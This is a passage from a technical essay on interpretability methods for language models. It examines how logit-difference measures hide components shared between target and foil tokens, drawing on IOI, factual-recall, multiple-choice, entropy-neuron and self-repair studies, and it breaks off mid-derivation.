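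This kind of cancellation is common, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a study of fast approximations to activation patching. They measured it on IOI prompts in models of several sizes, using a cancellation ratio. If $I_i$ is the effect of patching a component on prompt pair $i$, the ratio is

$$1-\frac{\left|\sum_i I_i\right|}{\sum_i |I_i|}$$

It is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Effects of +2, +1 and −1 give 0.5. Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the absolute values of the effects. This keeps F on the list of important components but discards the sign, so a component that always helps can get the same score as one that helps and harms equally often. Averaging the two word orders separately would be more informative for F.

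There is some evidence that word order matters in the real task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second. When it came second, four heads marked it with a signal that an automated labelling procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair", and this signal led one of the name mover heads to attend to it. When it came first, the same name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure. The head's inputs in the two cases pointed in partly opposite directions. It copied the right name in both cases, so its contributions to the logit difference need not cancel. But averaging its inputs over both kinds of prompt would partly cancel them, and the average would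 describe neither mechanism well.

Researchers sometimes want effects to cancel across prompts. Suppose a component always adds 1 to the logit for "Mary". If "Mary" is the target as often as the foil, this fixed preference averages out, as it should in a study of how the model tells the two roles apart. Subtracting the corrupted prompt's logit difference from the clean prompt's cancels the preference within a single pair of prompts, because the component changes both differences by the same amount. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls this second subtraction the canonical statistic in IOI-style circuit analysis.

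Scores can also cancel within one prompt, because many automated methods score each connection between two components at every token position and then add up the scores. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, tested how much this matters for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They ranked the connections once by absolute scores and once by scores that could cancel across positions. The top 1% of the two rankings differed in 17.1% of their connections, compared with 3.9% for rankings made by the same method from different subsets of the data.

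The total loss may be modest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that 7–13% of the absolute scores cancelled across positions in five models, on prompts with a repeated stretch of text. The tasks differ, but the two results are compatible, since a small overall loss can still displace particular connections from the top of a list. A sum near zero may also correctly estimate the effect of altering the connection at all positions at once. A separate score for each position is needed to show that the connection helps at one position and harms at another.

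### Cancelling on purpose

In 2021, a year before the IOI study, Jacovi and colleagues designed a method for text classifiers that cancels shared contributions. They wanted to shorten explanations by leaving out causes that the fact and the foil share. For example, an explanation of why a company hired someone rather than rejecting them needn't mention that the person applied.

In a classifier, each class has its own vector of weights, which plays the part of a token's unembedding vector. Jacovi and colleagues subtract the foil's vector from that of the predicted class to get $v$, and project the classifier's final internal representation $h$ onto it:

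$$C(h)=\frac{v\,v^{\top}}{v^{\top}v}\,h$$

This keeps the part of $h$ that lies along $v$ and discards everything in the blind set. The difference between the two logits stays the same because $v\cdot C(h)=v\cdot h$. But discarding a direction that supports both classes equally lowers both logits by the same amount, so a footnote in the paper is not quite right to state that the other directions can be discarded without influencing the two logits themselves. If the vectors for "Mary" and "John" in the toy model were orthogonal and equally long, the projection would change their logits from 6 and 3 to 1.5 and −1.5, subtracting 4.5 from each and keeping the difference of 3.

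To check the method, Jacovi and colleagues trained a classifier on texts with added artificial tokens that revealed the class. The method ranked these tokens, and the foils they ruled out, as the most contrastive. This is good evidence that the projection preserves a difference between two classes when there is one. The experiment didn't test whether the discarded part matters for the prediction.

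Recent papers still use this geometry. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) scores components by how well their outputs align with the direction that separates two answers, without patching. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the logit difference to study mistakes that Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models make on standard benchmarks. The target is the wrong token the model produced, and the foil is a better token. They argue that the subtraction removes shared computation irrelevant to the failure.

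That is plausible for the pairs they chose. In one case, a user forbids commas and Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, writes one anyway where " and" would have been acceptable. Whatever made the model continue the sentence supports both tokens, so it doesn't explain why the model broke the rule. Tan and colleagues also accepted a foil only if replacing the wrong token with it led to a correct answer, so equal support for both tokens can hardly have caused the failure. But this requirement and their other checks left usable pairs for only 17.0% to 40.7% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. For the other failures, they had no such pair to separate relevant computation from irrelevant computation.

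## Mechanisms that choose the kind of answer

Trained models contain components like A in the toy model, which promotes every name and so contributes nothing to the difference between two names. The most detailed evidence comes from *Summing Up The Facts*, a study of factual recall by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023). They gave Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and traced which components raised the logit of the right answer.

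### Two sets that overlap in the answer

Each prompt names a subject (the Colosseum) and a relation (is in the country of). For each prompt, Chughtai and colleagues drew up two sets of words. The set S holds things that are true of the subject, and the set R holds things that fit the relation. The right answer belongs to both:

| What the prompt asks for | Others in R | Others in S | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
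| Kobe Bryant's sport | golf, tennis | Lakers, NBA | basketball |
| The Eiffel Tower's country | China, Sudan | iron, Paris | France |
| Germany's capital | Rome, London | BMW, Rhine | Berlin |

Chughtai and colleagues then sorted the attention heads by where their contributions came from. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so direct logit attribution can split it into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. A head is a subject head if the subject's tokens contribute, on average, more than ten times as much to the answer through that head as the relation's tokens do. It is a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise. They admit that the cut-off of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

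Subject heads raise the logits of tokens for facts about the subject, even when those facts are irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one subject head raises "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads raise many members of R, and they raise the right answer about as much as the others. Each relation head raises some members more than others, but which ones it raises most hardly changes with the subject. Mixed heads combine the two behaviours.

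The MLPs at the last position act much like relation heads. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the three tokens that their summed output raises most are Niger, the first piece of "Burkina Faso", and Georgia. France is not among the top fifty.

None of these mechanisms has to determine the answer alone. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "France", "Paris" and "iron", while the relation heads and MLPs together add 2 to those of "France", "China" and "Sudan". "France" then gets 4 and each of the other words gets 2. If the foil is "China", the logit difference is 2, all of it from the subject heads. The relation heads and MLPs supply half of the total for "France", but their contribution cancels in the difference because they add the same amount to "China".

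In Pythia-2.8b the part that drops out is large. Chughtai and colleagues measured how much each class contributed to the answer's final logit, taking the average over the vocabulary as zero and leaving out several components that suppress the answer:

| Class | Share of the answer's logit | Contribution to the difference when the foil is also in R |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 18% | Remains |
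| Mixed heads | 27% | Shrinks to the part that favours the answer |
| Relation heads | 24% | Nearly vanishes, apart from fixed preferences |
| MLPs | 30% | Nearly vanishes, and can be negative |

A logit difference can leave out most of what a head adds to the correct answer's logit. When the prompt asks for the country of the Taj Mahal, one mixed head adds 1.11 to the logit of "India" and 0.91 to that of "Pakistan", so it contributes only 0.20 to the difference between them.

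The fixed preferences of relation heads make their scores slightly harder to interpret. A head that always raises "France" more than "Sudan" gets a positive score when "France" is the target and "Sudan" the foil, even though it would also raise "France" more if the prompt were about a monument in Khartoum. This effect cancels out over a set of prompts in which each country is the target as often as the foil.

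A large contribution to a logit may not matter for the output, so Chughtai and colleagues also removed the direct contribution of each class and measured the loss, the negative log-probability of the right answer. On the prompts about which country a landmark is in, the average loss was 0.51, which corresponds to a probability of about 60%. Removing the subject heads raised the loss by 250%, which lowered the probability to 17%, while removing the relation heads raised it by 710% and lowered the probability to 1.6%. Removing the relation heads raised the loss more than removing the subject heads for six of the eight relations tested. The exceptions were the leagues that athletes play in and the main nutrient in a food.

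A class of components that has little effect on a comparison of two countries can matter more to the answer than the class that has the most effect on that comparison. The study is small, with 106 handwritten prompts about ten relations, most of which have clear-cut answers such as sports and cities. But Chughtai and colleagues found the same three kinds of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the larger Pythia-6.9b.

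The classes are less distinct in Pythia-6.9b. One of its relation heads promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the words of the relation. When the researchers stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player. Evidently an earlier head had copied facts about the player onto those tokens. In a larger model, a head that seems only to set the kind of answer may also help choose the answer.

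### Answering with a letter

A model can learn to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter without learning which letter is right. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested three sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model on questions that require no knowledge, only matching a given word to one of four options. The 70-billion-parameter model did well. The 1-billion and 7-billion models did no better than chance, but their average loss was $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the same as if they gave each of the four letters a probability of 25%. They had learned to answer with A, B, C or D and gave almost no probability to any other token.

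In those two models, the logit difference between the right letter and a wrong one averages about zero. A researcher using this measure would find no behaviour to explain, even though some mechanism in each network reliably produces a letter.

For the 70-billion model, Lieberum and colleagues looked for the components that directly favour the right letter. If a component adds $\Delta_t$ to the logit of letter $t$, they scored it by

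$$\Delta_{\text{net}}=\Delta_{\text{correct}}-\frac14\sum_{t\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\Delta_t$$

A component that raises the logits of all four letters equally scores zero. The researchers chose this score knowingly, because they wanted to learn how the model identifies the right option. They also described the alternative of subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary, and wrote that a full investigation would need both scores.

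Of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, just 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive score. Some of these heads are called "uniform" because of how they spread their attention over the letters, but on average they favour the right letter. Separately, Lieberum and colleagues report that in early exploration they found several components that pick out the four letters from all other tokens. This is good evidence that such components exist, but the report gives neither their number nor the size of their effect.

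In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied three open models: Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. They multiplied the output of each layer's attention and of each MLP by the unembedding matrix to see which answer letters it promoted. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best continuation of a passage, Olmo's MLPs raised the logits of all four letters but left the difference between them near zero. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 of 32 produced the difference.

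There are two reasons to be cautious about this apparently clean division of labour. First, the measurement is in raw logits, which have no fixed zero, and the study found that Olmo's final layer raises the logit of every token without changing the probabilities. Raw logits therefore can't show on their own that the MLPs favour letters over other tokens. Second, the division does not hold among attention heads. Only one to four heads in each layer had a noticeable effect on the letters, and the heads that raised the letters as a group were mostly the same ones that separated them from each other.

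Lieberum and colleagues suggest that a "correct letter" head searches partly for any answer label, which rules out the other tokens in the prompt, and partly for the label in the right position. If so, comparing the logits of different letters misses the head's search for any answer label but still identifies the head.

Changing the prompt gives stronger evidence that a model settles the kind of answer separately. When Wiegreffe and colleagues put three solved examples before each question, Olmo's last layers raised the logits of all four letters, and the predicted letter took nearly all of the probability. This did not happen without the examples, although accuracy was similar when measured by comparing only the four letters. The examples affected how likely the model was to answer with a letter much more than they affected which letter it preferred.

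On ordinary multiple-choice questions, Olmo seems to select an option before it settles on answering with a letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the same question with the right option under different letters and swapped the residual stream at the last token between the runs, one layer at a time. Swapping it after layer 24 switched the answer, an effect they traced to a single attention head. The letters' logits began to differ from one another only at layer 26. The choice was therefore already present, perhaps as a position in the list, before later layers turned it into a letter.

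The expected order did appear when they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X. Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and then switched abruptly to the right label, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. In these cases the models promoted answer letters in general before the specific label. Olmo did not show this intermediate step when the labels were 1, 2, 3 and 4.

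More recent work mostly concerns which option the model selects. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) divides the task into finding the correct option and matching it to its label. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, pairs each question with one in which the correct option has moved, the letters have changed, or both, so both prompts still require a label as the answer. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) measures how internal features affect the logit difference between correct and wrong answers. A component that raised all the labels' logits equally would score zero on that measure and would have the same effect in both prompts of an *MIB* pair.

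### Why a name at all

Chughtai and colleagues point out that in the IOI task, GPT-2 small also has to predict both that the next word should be a name and which name it should be. They argue that the IOI circuit explains only the choice of name, and they attribute this gap to the use of the logit difference and to the heavily templated prompts.

The templates matter because Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside their circuit with averages. They computed these averages over sentences with the same template, but with three unrelated names in place of "Mary", "John" and "John". The next word in these sentences should also be a name, so a head that promotes names in general still does so in its average output. Wang and colleagues note that averaging removes what varies, such as which name a head outputs, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it outputs a name.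 They wanted to keep grammatical information unrelated to telling the names apart.

Because the MLPs were also unchanged, whatever makes GPT-2 small expect a name could keep working throughout the test, and measuring the probability of "Mary" instead of the logit difference would not have revealed it. The prompts hide name selection by not varying its cause, and the subtraction also hides its effect.

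Factual recall gives a rough idea of how much the choice of prompts can hide. Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the five most important relation heads for "plays the sport of" between prompts about different athletes. On average, the swap improved neither the logit difference between the two athletes' sports nor the log-probability of the correct sport, and they concluded that the heads do not meaningfully depend on the subject. Yet removing the relation heads' direct contribution on the same kind of prompt raised the loss by 254%.

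| Change to the relation heads | Logit difference between two sports | Log-probability of the right sport |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in their outputs from another athlete's prompt | Little effect | Little effect |
| Remove their direct contribution | Little effect expected | Large drop |

The lower left entry is a prediction based on the finding that these heads raise the logits of many sports about equally. The two experiments also differ in that one altered five heads, while the other removed only the direct contribution of the whole class of heads. Even so, a researcher would need to change both the intervention and the measure to see what the relation heads do.

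Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the same limit with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people, but not a circuit that makes the answer a country. Patching between prompts that differ in the relation, such as one about the Colosseum's city and one about its country, would reveal which components determine the kind of answer. For the IOI task, the equivalent would be to compare the usual prompt with one whose answer is a different kind of word.

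In one test, Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence that mentioned the subject, "John" in the running example, once more. The mean logit difference rose only from 3.55 to 3.64, but the mean probability of the right name rose from 49% to 59%. At these values, the change in logit difference would raise the right name's share of the two names' combined probability only from 97.2% to 97.4%. Most of the ten-point gain must therefore have come from probability previously assigned to other tokens, and an analysis of the logit difference would miss it.

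The circuit also contains heads that promote both names. When Wang and colleagues examined the eight backup heads with the name movers intact, they found two that attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both. They had included these two only because the heads affected the logit difference after the name movers were removed. The name movers also raise the logit of "Mary" relative to "the" as well as "John". So the circuit probably includes part of the mechanism that selects a name, but the tests don't show how much.

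The MLPs may also help choose the kind of answer. GPT-2 small can still do the task without any one of its MLPs, except the first, but fails if all the later ones are removed together. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs to future work. If they resemble the MLPs in Pythia-2.8b, some of their contribution supports names in general.

### Blind spot or deliberate control

Whether the omission is a fault depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. The case for calling it incomplete runs as follows:

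1. GPT-2 small produces "Mary" only if a name beats other kinds of word and "Mary" beats the other names.
2. Some components make a name beat other kinds of word, and removing them would change the output.
3. An account of how a model produces an output is incomplete if it omits components whose removal would change that output.
4. The methods behind the IOI circuit can't detect components that only promote names in general, so the circuit may omit them.

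The probability of "Mary" equals the probability that the output is a name multiplied by the probability of "Mary" given that it is a name, so "Mary" can only be likely if a name is likely. GPT-2 small may have separate components that make a name likely. This is inferred from other models, and the losses in Pythia-2.8b make it plausible, but the IOI study did not measure the effect of any such components.

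The rule about completeness is too strong as it stands. Removing the first MLP also ruins GPT-2 small's performance on the IOI task, and so would removing the embeddings. An explanation that had to include every component whose removal ruins performance would soon include most of the network. We take some machinery for granted in every explanation. When we explain why Johnson won a race, for example, we assume that he can run.

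But selecting a name rather than another kind of word is hard to dismiss as background. "The" is a plausible alternative to a name on these prompts, and GPT-2 small nearly always failed to produce the right name on the prompts about "the keys". If the right name still had a higher logit than the wrong one on those prompts, a circuit that explains the difference between the two names' logits would not explain the failures.

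Heimersheim and Nanda see the matter from the other side. They count it as a strength of the logit difference that it is insensitive to the "is the next token a name?" circuit, and as a weakness of log-probability that it can't tell a component that raises both names from one that raises only the right one. Their position can be put as an argument too:

1. The question is why the model prefers "Mary" to "John".
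2. A component that raises both names equally doesn't help to answer that question.
3. The logit difference removes the contributions of such components and keeps those that separate the names.

On this view, subtracting one logit from the other is a control, like comparing two patients of the same age to rule out age as the cause of a disease. Lipton's Difference Condition supports this view. It is a good defence of the measurement, but not of leaving the shared cause out of an explanation of why the model produced "Mary".

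The defence also works better for direct effects than for total effects, because a mechanism that sets the kind of answer can influence which answer of that kind the model chooses. Pythia-2.8b has a subject head that attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city. The words "in the country of" therefore raise every country's logit through the relation heads and also strengthen a head that favours France over Germany. The relation is then part of the answer to "why France rather than Germany?", so it would be wrong to treat it purely as a shared cause. Patching between prompts with different relations could detect this indirect effect even with the logit difference as the measure, but patching between prompts with different landmarks would miss it because the relation stays the same.

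The two sides mostly agree, but they still dispute how to describe the results. Nanda is an author of both papers, and Chughtai and colleagues accept that researchers can validly study which name the model picks, given that it picks a name. They ask researchers to say explicitly that part of the behaviour remains unexplained.

Wang and colleagues describe what their circuit explains in both narrow and broad terms. Where they validate the circuit, they say it explains how the model "produces a high logit difference" between the two names, which is accurate. In the abstract, they say it explains how GPT-2 small "performs a natural language task", which they define as predicting the right name as the next token. In their summary, the algorithm identifies the names in the sentence, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains, but none of these steps determines that the next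 token should be a name.

The main figure, 87% of the model's performance, has the same ambiguity, because performance here means the mean logit difference. A circuit could match the full model on that measure and still rarely produce "Mary".

Lieberum and colleagues are more explicit, stating twice that they left out the components that identify the set of possible answers. But they also write that their 45 components recover almost all of the model's performance. They tested this by inserting the activations of all 45 from one multiple-choice question into a run on another, which recovered most of the loss. Although they calculated the loss over the full vocabulary, this result doesn't show that the 45 components are enough to produce the right letter, because both prompts were multiple-choice questions and the other 5,155 components could still promote letters in general.

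Explanations shown to users can also make a narrow result seem broader than it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) selects heads that raise one candidate answer relative to another, then highlights the prompt words those heads attend to as the evidence behind the model's decision. This suits its experiments, which treat the answer as a choice between a few candidates. But if both candidates were countries, the method would not select a head that attended to "in the country of" and raised both equally, and a user who saw the highlights could easily conclude that those words had not affected the answer.

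## When the difference moves without a preference for either token

A researcher who looks only at the logit difference between two names can miss a component that matters to the output but leaves the difference unchanged. The researcher can also see a component change the difference and wrongly conclude that it favours the target over the foil.

The table shows three ways in which a further component could change the logits of the toy model of five components.

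| Change | Mary | John | Alice | the | Logit difference | P(Mary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Add 2 to "Mary" | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.97 |
| Subtract 2 from "John" | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.84 |
| Halve every logit | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.55 |

### A better target or a worse foil

Adding 2 to the logit of "Mary" or subtracting 2 from the logit of "John" raises the difference from 3 to 5. Adding 2 to "Mary" lowers the probability of every other token, so "the" drops from 0.11 to 0.02. Subtracting 2 from "John" lowers only the probability of "John", which was already just 0.04, so "the" stays at 0.11.

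Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a duplicated name. In the IOI sentence that name is "John", so the component adds 1 to the difference between "Mary" and "John". It would behave the same way if the other name were "Alice", or if there were no other name. It helps explain why the model did not prefer "John", but it has nothing to do with "Mary" in particular.

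Checking the two tokens separately, as they advise, requires care with log-probabilities, because the target's log-probability can barely rise once the target is the model's top choice. In the toy model, a component that adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" raises the log-probability of "Mary" by only 0.18 and lowers that of "John" by 1.82. A component that subtracts 2 from the logit of "John" changes the two log-probabilities by +0.04 and −1.96. From these two tokens alone, both components seem to suppress "John".

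The log-probability of a third token, "the", distinguishes the two cases because it falls by 1.82 in the first and rises by 0.04 in the second. Centred logits also work well in a real model. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so adding 2 to one logit hardly changes the average, and nearly all of the change appears in that token's centred logit.

### Damage that looks like recovery

Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A researcher copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, and this disrupts the network so badly that every token gets the same logit. The difference is now 0, halfway between −3 and +3, so the patch scores 0.5. The patched network has no preference among tokens, but the researcher would report that the component restores half of the model's preference for "Mary".

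Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can raise the logit difference without favoring either token. A corrupted run usually gives the foil a high probability, so "any patch that indiscriminately damages the model" makes the foil less likely and raises the difference. In their comparison of measures, they mark only the logit difference as definitely open to this error. They mark the single logit "maybe", and the log-probability and the probability "no". They still trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

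The target's probability does show severe damage. Suppose the corrupted run gives "John" 49% and the target, "Mary", 1.4%, the reverse of GPT-2 small's averages on clean prompts. If a patch makes all 50,257 logits equal, each token gets 0.002%. "Mary" is then about 700 times less probable than before the patch, even though the score is 0.5.

Milder damage is harder to detect because the target's probability can rise along with the score, as it would in a real recovery. Suppose the toy model's corrupted run has logits of 3 for "Mary", 6 for "John", 3 for "Alice" and 4 for "the". Halving them gives a score of 0.25 and raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.04 to 0.12, because flattening a distribution moves probability to its unlikely tokens. The probability of "Alice" also rises from 0.04 to 0.12, which would not happen if the patch had restored the information that the answer is "Mary".

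A patch that only flattens the logits, shrinking the differences between them, can raise a negative logit difference to zero but no further. If the clean and corrupted differences are +3 and −3, such a patch can't score above 0.5. If they are +1 and −3, the limit is 0.75. Flattening alone can't explain a score above the limit.

### Rescaling every logit

A component that halves every logit doesn't change the ranking, but it shrinks the lead of whichever token is ahead, so the sign of its effect on the difference depends on which token that is. On the clean prompt, it would cut the difference from 3 to 1.5 and seem to favour "John". On a prompt where "John" was ahead, it would shrink the lead of "John" instead.

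Some neurons can change a logit difference while barely favoring either token directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how one such kind, entropy neurons, works. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over tokens. A neuron is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP, and it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Entropy neurons are in the last MLP. In GPT-2 small, their vectors are unusually long but hardly change any logit directly.

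This is possible because the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream almost to zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. Their output makes the final vector longer without pointing it toward any token. The vector's standard deviation $\sigma$ goes up, so the final layer normalisation divides by a larger number and the differences between logits all shrink by the same factor.

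Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing a neuron's activation at its average and measuring the change in loss, once with $\sigma$ free to change and once with $\sigma$ held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For entropy neurons the difference was large, and the change in $\sigma$ accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2. In Pythia and Gemma the share was 30–40%, so rescaling only partly explains the effect of entropy neurons in those models.

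The clearest example involves repeated text. When GPT-2 small reads the same 100 tokens twice, it becomes very confident during the second copy because its induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues prevented one entropy neuron's activation during the second copy from rising above its average during the first copy. The entropy of the output fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse and reduces the penalty for confident mistakes.

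They also disabled three induction heads, and the neuron's activation dropped nearly to its level in the first copy. An induction head can therefore raise the copied token's logit directly and activate a neuron that reduces that token's lead. *INTRYGUE* (2026) notes that the evidence for this link comes only from exact repetition, in artificial sequences and short natural phrases.

Later studies have found entropy neurons in newer models. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) selected 12 of them in the last layer of Phi-1.5. In Llama-3-8B, entropy neurons had shorter output vectors than other neurons, so a long vector does not reliably identify them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with almost identical properties.

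The mechanism's contribution to a model's performance is less clear. Baroni and colleagues confirmed that these neurons are inactive in the GPT-2 models they had fine-tuned to run without layer normalisation. On text filtered to resemble GPT-2's training data, these models' loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparable model, so GPT-2 can evidently predict text about as well without regulating confidence this way. The mechanism still can't be safely ignored in the original models, because it affects the difference between any two logits there.

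Removing an ordinary component can change $\sigma$ too. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the right answer. $\sigma$ fell in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and in every case when they set the output to zero. A smaller $\sigma$ enlarges all the remaining logits, which partly makes up for the loss of the head. As a rough indication, they estimate that across models this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on the right token's logit.

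Scaling all the logits by the same factor changes a logit difference less than a single logit, because the difference is usually a smaller number. In the TransformerLens example, the logit of "Mary" was 18.09, which was 2.74 higher than the logit of "John". If every logit grows by 2%, the logit of "Mary" rises by 0.36 and the difference by only 0.05.

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. If such a neuron adds $\alpha \log f_t$ to the logit of a token with frequency $f_t$, then it changes the logit difference by

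$$\alpha\,\log\frac{f_{\text{target}}}{f_{\text{foil}}}$$

The logit difference between two equally common names doesn't change. If the target is ten times as common as the foil, the difference changes by $2.3\alpha$. They didn't measure pairs of tokens, so these are predictions from the mechanism they describe.

The sign of $\alpha$ can be the opposite of what one would expect. A neuron in Pythia 410M brings the output closer to overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This works because the model overpredicts common tokens on average. With "the" as the foil, such a neuron would seem to support "Mary", even though it doesn't respond to anything about Mary in the sentence.

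Exchanging the names' roles across prompts averages out the frequency effect, along with any other fixed preference. It does not average out rescaling, which reduces the target's lead whichever name is the target. To detect rescaling, a researcher can repeat the intervention with $\sigma$ held fixed, or compare several pairs of tokens. In the toy model, halving every logit halves the gap between "the" and "Alice" as well as the gap between "Mary" and "John", whereas a component that favoured "Mary" would not change the gap between "the" and "Alice".

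### Later heads that respond to a prediction

Component D in the toy model adds 1 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John", so its direct contribution to their difference is zero. If a later head, G, cancels 70% of what D adds to "John" and none of what it adds to "Mary", removing D lowers the "Mary" logit by 1 but the "John" logit by only 0.3, because G no longer has anything to cancel. The difference falls by 0.7, so D has a total effect on it despite adding the same amount to both logits. If G cancelled 70% of the rise in "Mary" instead, removing D would raise the difference by 0.7, and D would seem to favour "John".

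Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that resemble G, called negative name mover heads, in layers 10 and 11. They tested these heads by reversing the sign of their output. When a head attended to a name, that name was among the reversed output's five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the layer-10 head does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right answer, "war", more probable. Removing everything the head does except this preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's output. The head's weights also support this account, since for 85% of the vocabulary, a token the head attends to is among the ten tokens it suppresses most.

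In the IOI task, the name movers have already raised the logit of "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers that logit, which makes its contribution to the logit difference negative. The head would suppress "John" instead if the earlier layers had predicted "John", so its negative contribution doesn't show that it favours "John". Without the head's direct effect, GPT-2 small goes from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the head may be useful partly because it moderates confident copying. McDougall and colleagues don't claim to know why such heads form.

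Negative heads also make it harder to judge a circuit by its logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit can seem to recover all of a model's performance with only half of the helpful components if it leaves out the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues got a closer match to the full model's mean logit difference with a simpler circuit that left out the negative and backup name movers. It was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their complete circuit was off by 0.46.

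### Self-repair

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, removing all three name movers cut the logit difference by only 5%, partly because the negative heads then suppressed "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the difference changed after the removal, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation. These heads had less to suppress because "Mary" was no longer strongly predicted. The backup heads also compensated, by attending more to "Mary" and copying it.

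Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues measured this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced the output of an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers made up about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from later attention layers contributing more, and the rest came from MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit and now lowered it less. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout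 gives rise to backup heads.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text too when they removed single heads. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the original contribution on the next, so it is unsafe to correct a patching score by a standard factor. Small groups of neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

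These two studies measured one token's logit, not a logit difference. Self-repair of the difference equals the repair of the target minus the repair of the foil. If later layers restore both by the same amount, the difference is not repaired. If they restore only the foil, the difference falls by more than the head's direct contribution to it.

In many newer models, later layers counteract earlier ones even when the model is left intact. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. (Zero means the vectors are unrelated, and −1 means they are exact opposites.) Doubling a layer's output made the next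 layer oppose it more strongly, and removing the output often made the next layer add something similar to what was missing.

They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Phi, so the IOI results may understate how much later layers react in other models. But they compared whole vectors, and much of the correction may lie in directions that don't affect the two logits. Their experiments also suggest that the next layer corrects selectively, cancelling some directions completely and reinforcing others.

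Path patching can separate a component's direct effect from the reactions of later components. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two arrangements of components A and B. A affects the output only through B in the first, while in the second A affects the output directly and B boosts or cancels that effect. Ordinary patching of A and B gives the same results for both arrangements. Patching only the direct path from A to the output shows whether that path exists.

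### When a shared contribution drops out

A single equation covers both rescaling and later reactions. Rushing and Nanda derived a version for one logit and a head with no components after it. Subtracting the foil's version from the target's and adding a term for later components gives the total change in the logit difference after an intervention:

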